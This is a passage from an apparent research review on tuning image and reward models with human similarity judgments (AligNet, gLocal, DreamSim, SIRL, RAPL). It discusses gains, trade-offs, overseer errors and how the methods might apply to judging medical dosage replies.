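A comparison of the two teachers shows that the human judgments added 10 to 19 percentage points on broad questions but only 3 to 7 on fine ones. Any improvement on fine questions is somewhat surprising, because people's choices about THINGS mostly concern broad differences. But fine questions, where the gain was smaller, matter more for preference pairs. In another dataset, similarity ratings within a single category showed gains for animals and cars but no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables.

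On broad questions, the AligNet models scored higher than the 62% agreement among people. However, the human figure compares one person with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet, while the models' figures compare them with the majority of everyone, which is less noisy. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the models predict people's judgments better than people do.

AligNet's students also improved at other tasks. When they had one labelled image per category to learn from, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They improved on tests where the images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as new breeds of dog. On photographs chosen because image models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

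Most of the improvement in learning from one example also appeared in the control group, whose teacher had no human data, so it came from copying a strong model on well-chosen triplets. Human judgments added a small but consistent amount. This is a more direct test of whether agreement with people helps than Sucholutsky and Griffiths's comparison of existing models, because the two groups of students here differ only in the human judgments behind their teachers.

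AligNet hardly affected low-level perception. On a test in which people judge which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original, every model's score changed by less than 2 percentage points for every type of distortion. Most changes were slight improvements, but DINOv1 did worse on one group of distortions. The researchers expected little change because they tested the models' early layers, while AligNet trains the final representation.

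### When tuning harms other abilities

Teaching a model people's broad similarity judgments can make it worse at finer ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues also applied the same kind of linear transformation they used for the teacher directly to the smaller models, without the later steps. The accuracy of the smallest, ViT-S, rose from 40% to 46% on broad questions, but fell from 51% to 43% on fine questions and from 92% to 85% on questions with two images from one class and one from another. A linear transformation can make the representations of different animals more alike only by giving less weight to some directions, and those directions may also distinguish one animal from another.

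An earlier method, gLocal, was meant to avoid this. It also fits a linear transformation to the THINGS choices, but checks on a second set of images that near neighbours stay near. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, a transformation without this check agreed slightly better with people but did worse on other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that gLocal keeps performance on other tasks about the same or improves it slightly.

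DreamSim tunes image models on a different kind of judgment, about pictures that share features that fall between low-level detail and broad category. Rajabi and colleagues cite evidence that models tuned this way are better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other pictures, and dividing a picture into parts. In their own experiment, people saw photographs for a tenth of a second each while electrodes recorded their brain activity, and a program used the recording to identify which of 200 photographs a person had seen. The program was right 21% of the time with DINOv2 embeddings and 42% of the time with a DreamSim-tuned version. Tuning with gLocal instead made little difference.

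Rajabi and colleagues attribute this to how well the judgments fit the task. A brief glimpse mainly conveys shape, orientation and colour, which DreamSim's judgments reflect better than the THINGS choices do. The gain was also much smaller when the program was tested on recordings from a person it had not trained on, with accuracy rising only from 9.3% to 10.2% for DINOv2.

So the benefit of tuning depends on whether people judged the kind of similarity the task needs. Wynn and colleagues likewise found that human-like similarities helped a learner predict ratings of morality but not of difficulty. For a medical chatbot, general judgments about which replies are alike may help little, and could do harm if they lead the model to treat all dosage advice as much the same.

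### Should the model copy the overseer?

The model's similarity judgments may be more accurate than the overseer's. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement may not be desirable. Suppose a model already places the 0.5 mg reply at a squared distance of 1 from its paraphrase and 4 from the 5 mg reply. A tired overseer misses the decimal point and picks the two dosage replies as the most similar pair. With a margin of 1, the triplet loss is again 4, and training pulls the two dosage replies together. SIRL then keeps the embedding fixed, so later preference labels could do little to separate them. Bobu and Peng's definition carries a similar risk, because its penalty on extra dimensions favours removing whatever the person doesn't represent.

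This objection is strongest when the overseer is not an expert, and weaker when a doctor is teaching a general-purpose model about doses. A developer could also use similarity judgments only to separate replies, never to bring them closer. The model would then lose the benefit of learning to treat paraphrases alike, but failing to do that is usually less harmful than treating different replies as the same.

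Overseers also differ from one another, and pooling their answers can hide this. Suppose half are doctors, who group replies by dose, and half are proofreaders, who group them by wording. AligNet's method would turn their answers into a 50% probability for each pair, so the model would learn to be unsure even though every overseer is certain. SIRL's embedding worked about as well for people who hadn't contributed to it, which suggests that pooling can work, but all ten participants had heard the same description of what mattered.

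Similarity also depends on context, which is harder to deal with. AligNet gives each pair of images one similarity score, whatever the purpose of the comparison. In a follow-up test, 49 people rated the similarity of image pairs on which AligNet and the control model disagreed most. Their ratings correlated with AligNet's similarities at 0.64 and with the control's at −0.12. But the researchers had told them to ignore superficial visual features. Someone matching pictures by colour might have preferred the control.

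SIRL collects similarity judgments that are meant to apply to many tasks, so they can be reused, but people have to guess which features count. RAPL takes its judgments from preferences about one task, which makes the context clear but means that a new task needs new rankings. RAPL's approach seems safer when an error in one feature, such as a dose, is much more serious than errors in others. A developer could also keep SIRL's question and add the purpose to it, for example by asking which two replies would have the most similar effect on the patient.

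### Moving from images to replies

SIRL and RAPL were tested on robots, and AligNet on image models, so their results don't show what would happen to a reward model for text. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the approach could also help language models, because training mostly teaches those models to distinguish between likely next words, and teaches them less about how distant concepts relate. They also gave the Levels questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025 that accepts images. It scored 61% on both broad and fine questions, below all the AligNet models on the broad ones and about level with them on the fine ones.

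AligNet's way of choosing triplets would work poorly for text. It takes two items from one cluster and a third from another, which for replies would typically mean two pieces of medical advice and a recipe. A model needs little training to pick the recipe as the odd one out. Triplets of edited dosage replies, like those for measuring agreement, would be more useful. The choice matters a great deal, because students trained on random triplets of images did consistently and substantially worse than those trained on AligNet's.

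The penalty on the teacher's transformation would also make it hard to separate the two dosage replies. Stretching one direction enough to move them from 0.01 apart to 1 apart incurs nearly 10,000 times the penalty of doubling that direction's scale. If the penalty prevented this stretch, the teacher would go on labelling the two doses as nearly identical, and its students would be trained on that error in millions of triplets. The developer would have to relax the penalty for that direction or start from a teacher that already separates doses.

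Even then, similarity questions would have to improve the reward model more than extra preference pairs would. A fair test would give two groups of doctors the same amount of time. One group would spend it all on preference pairs, and the other would divide it between preference pairs and triplet questions about the same replies. The researcher would count how often each group's reward model scores a wrong dose above the correct one for drugs that neither group had labelled.
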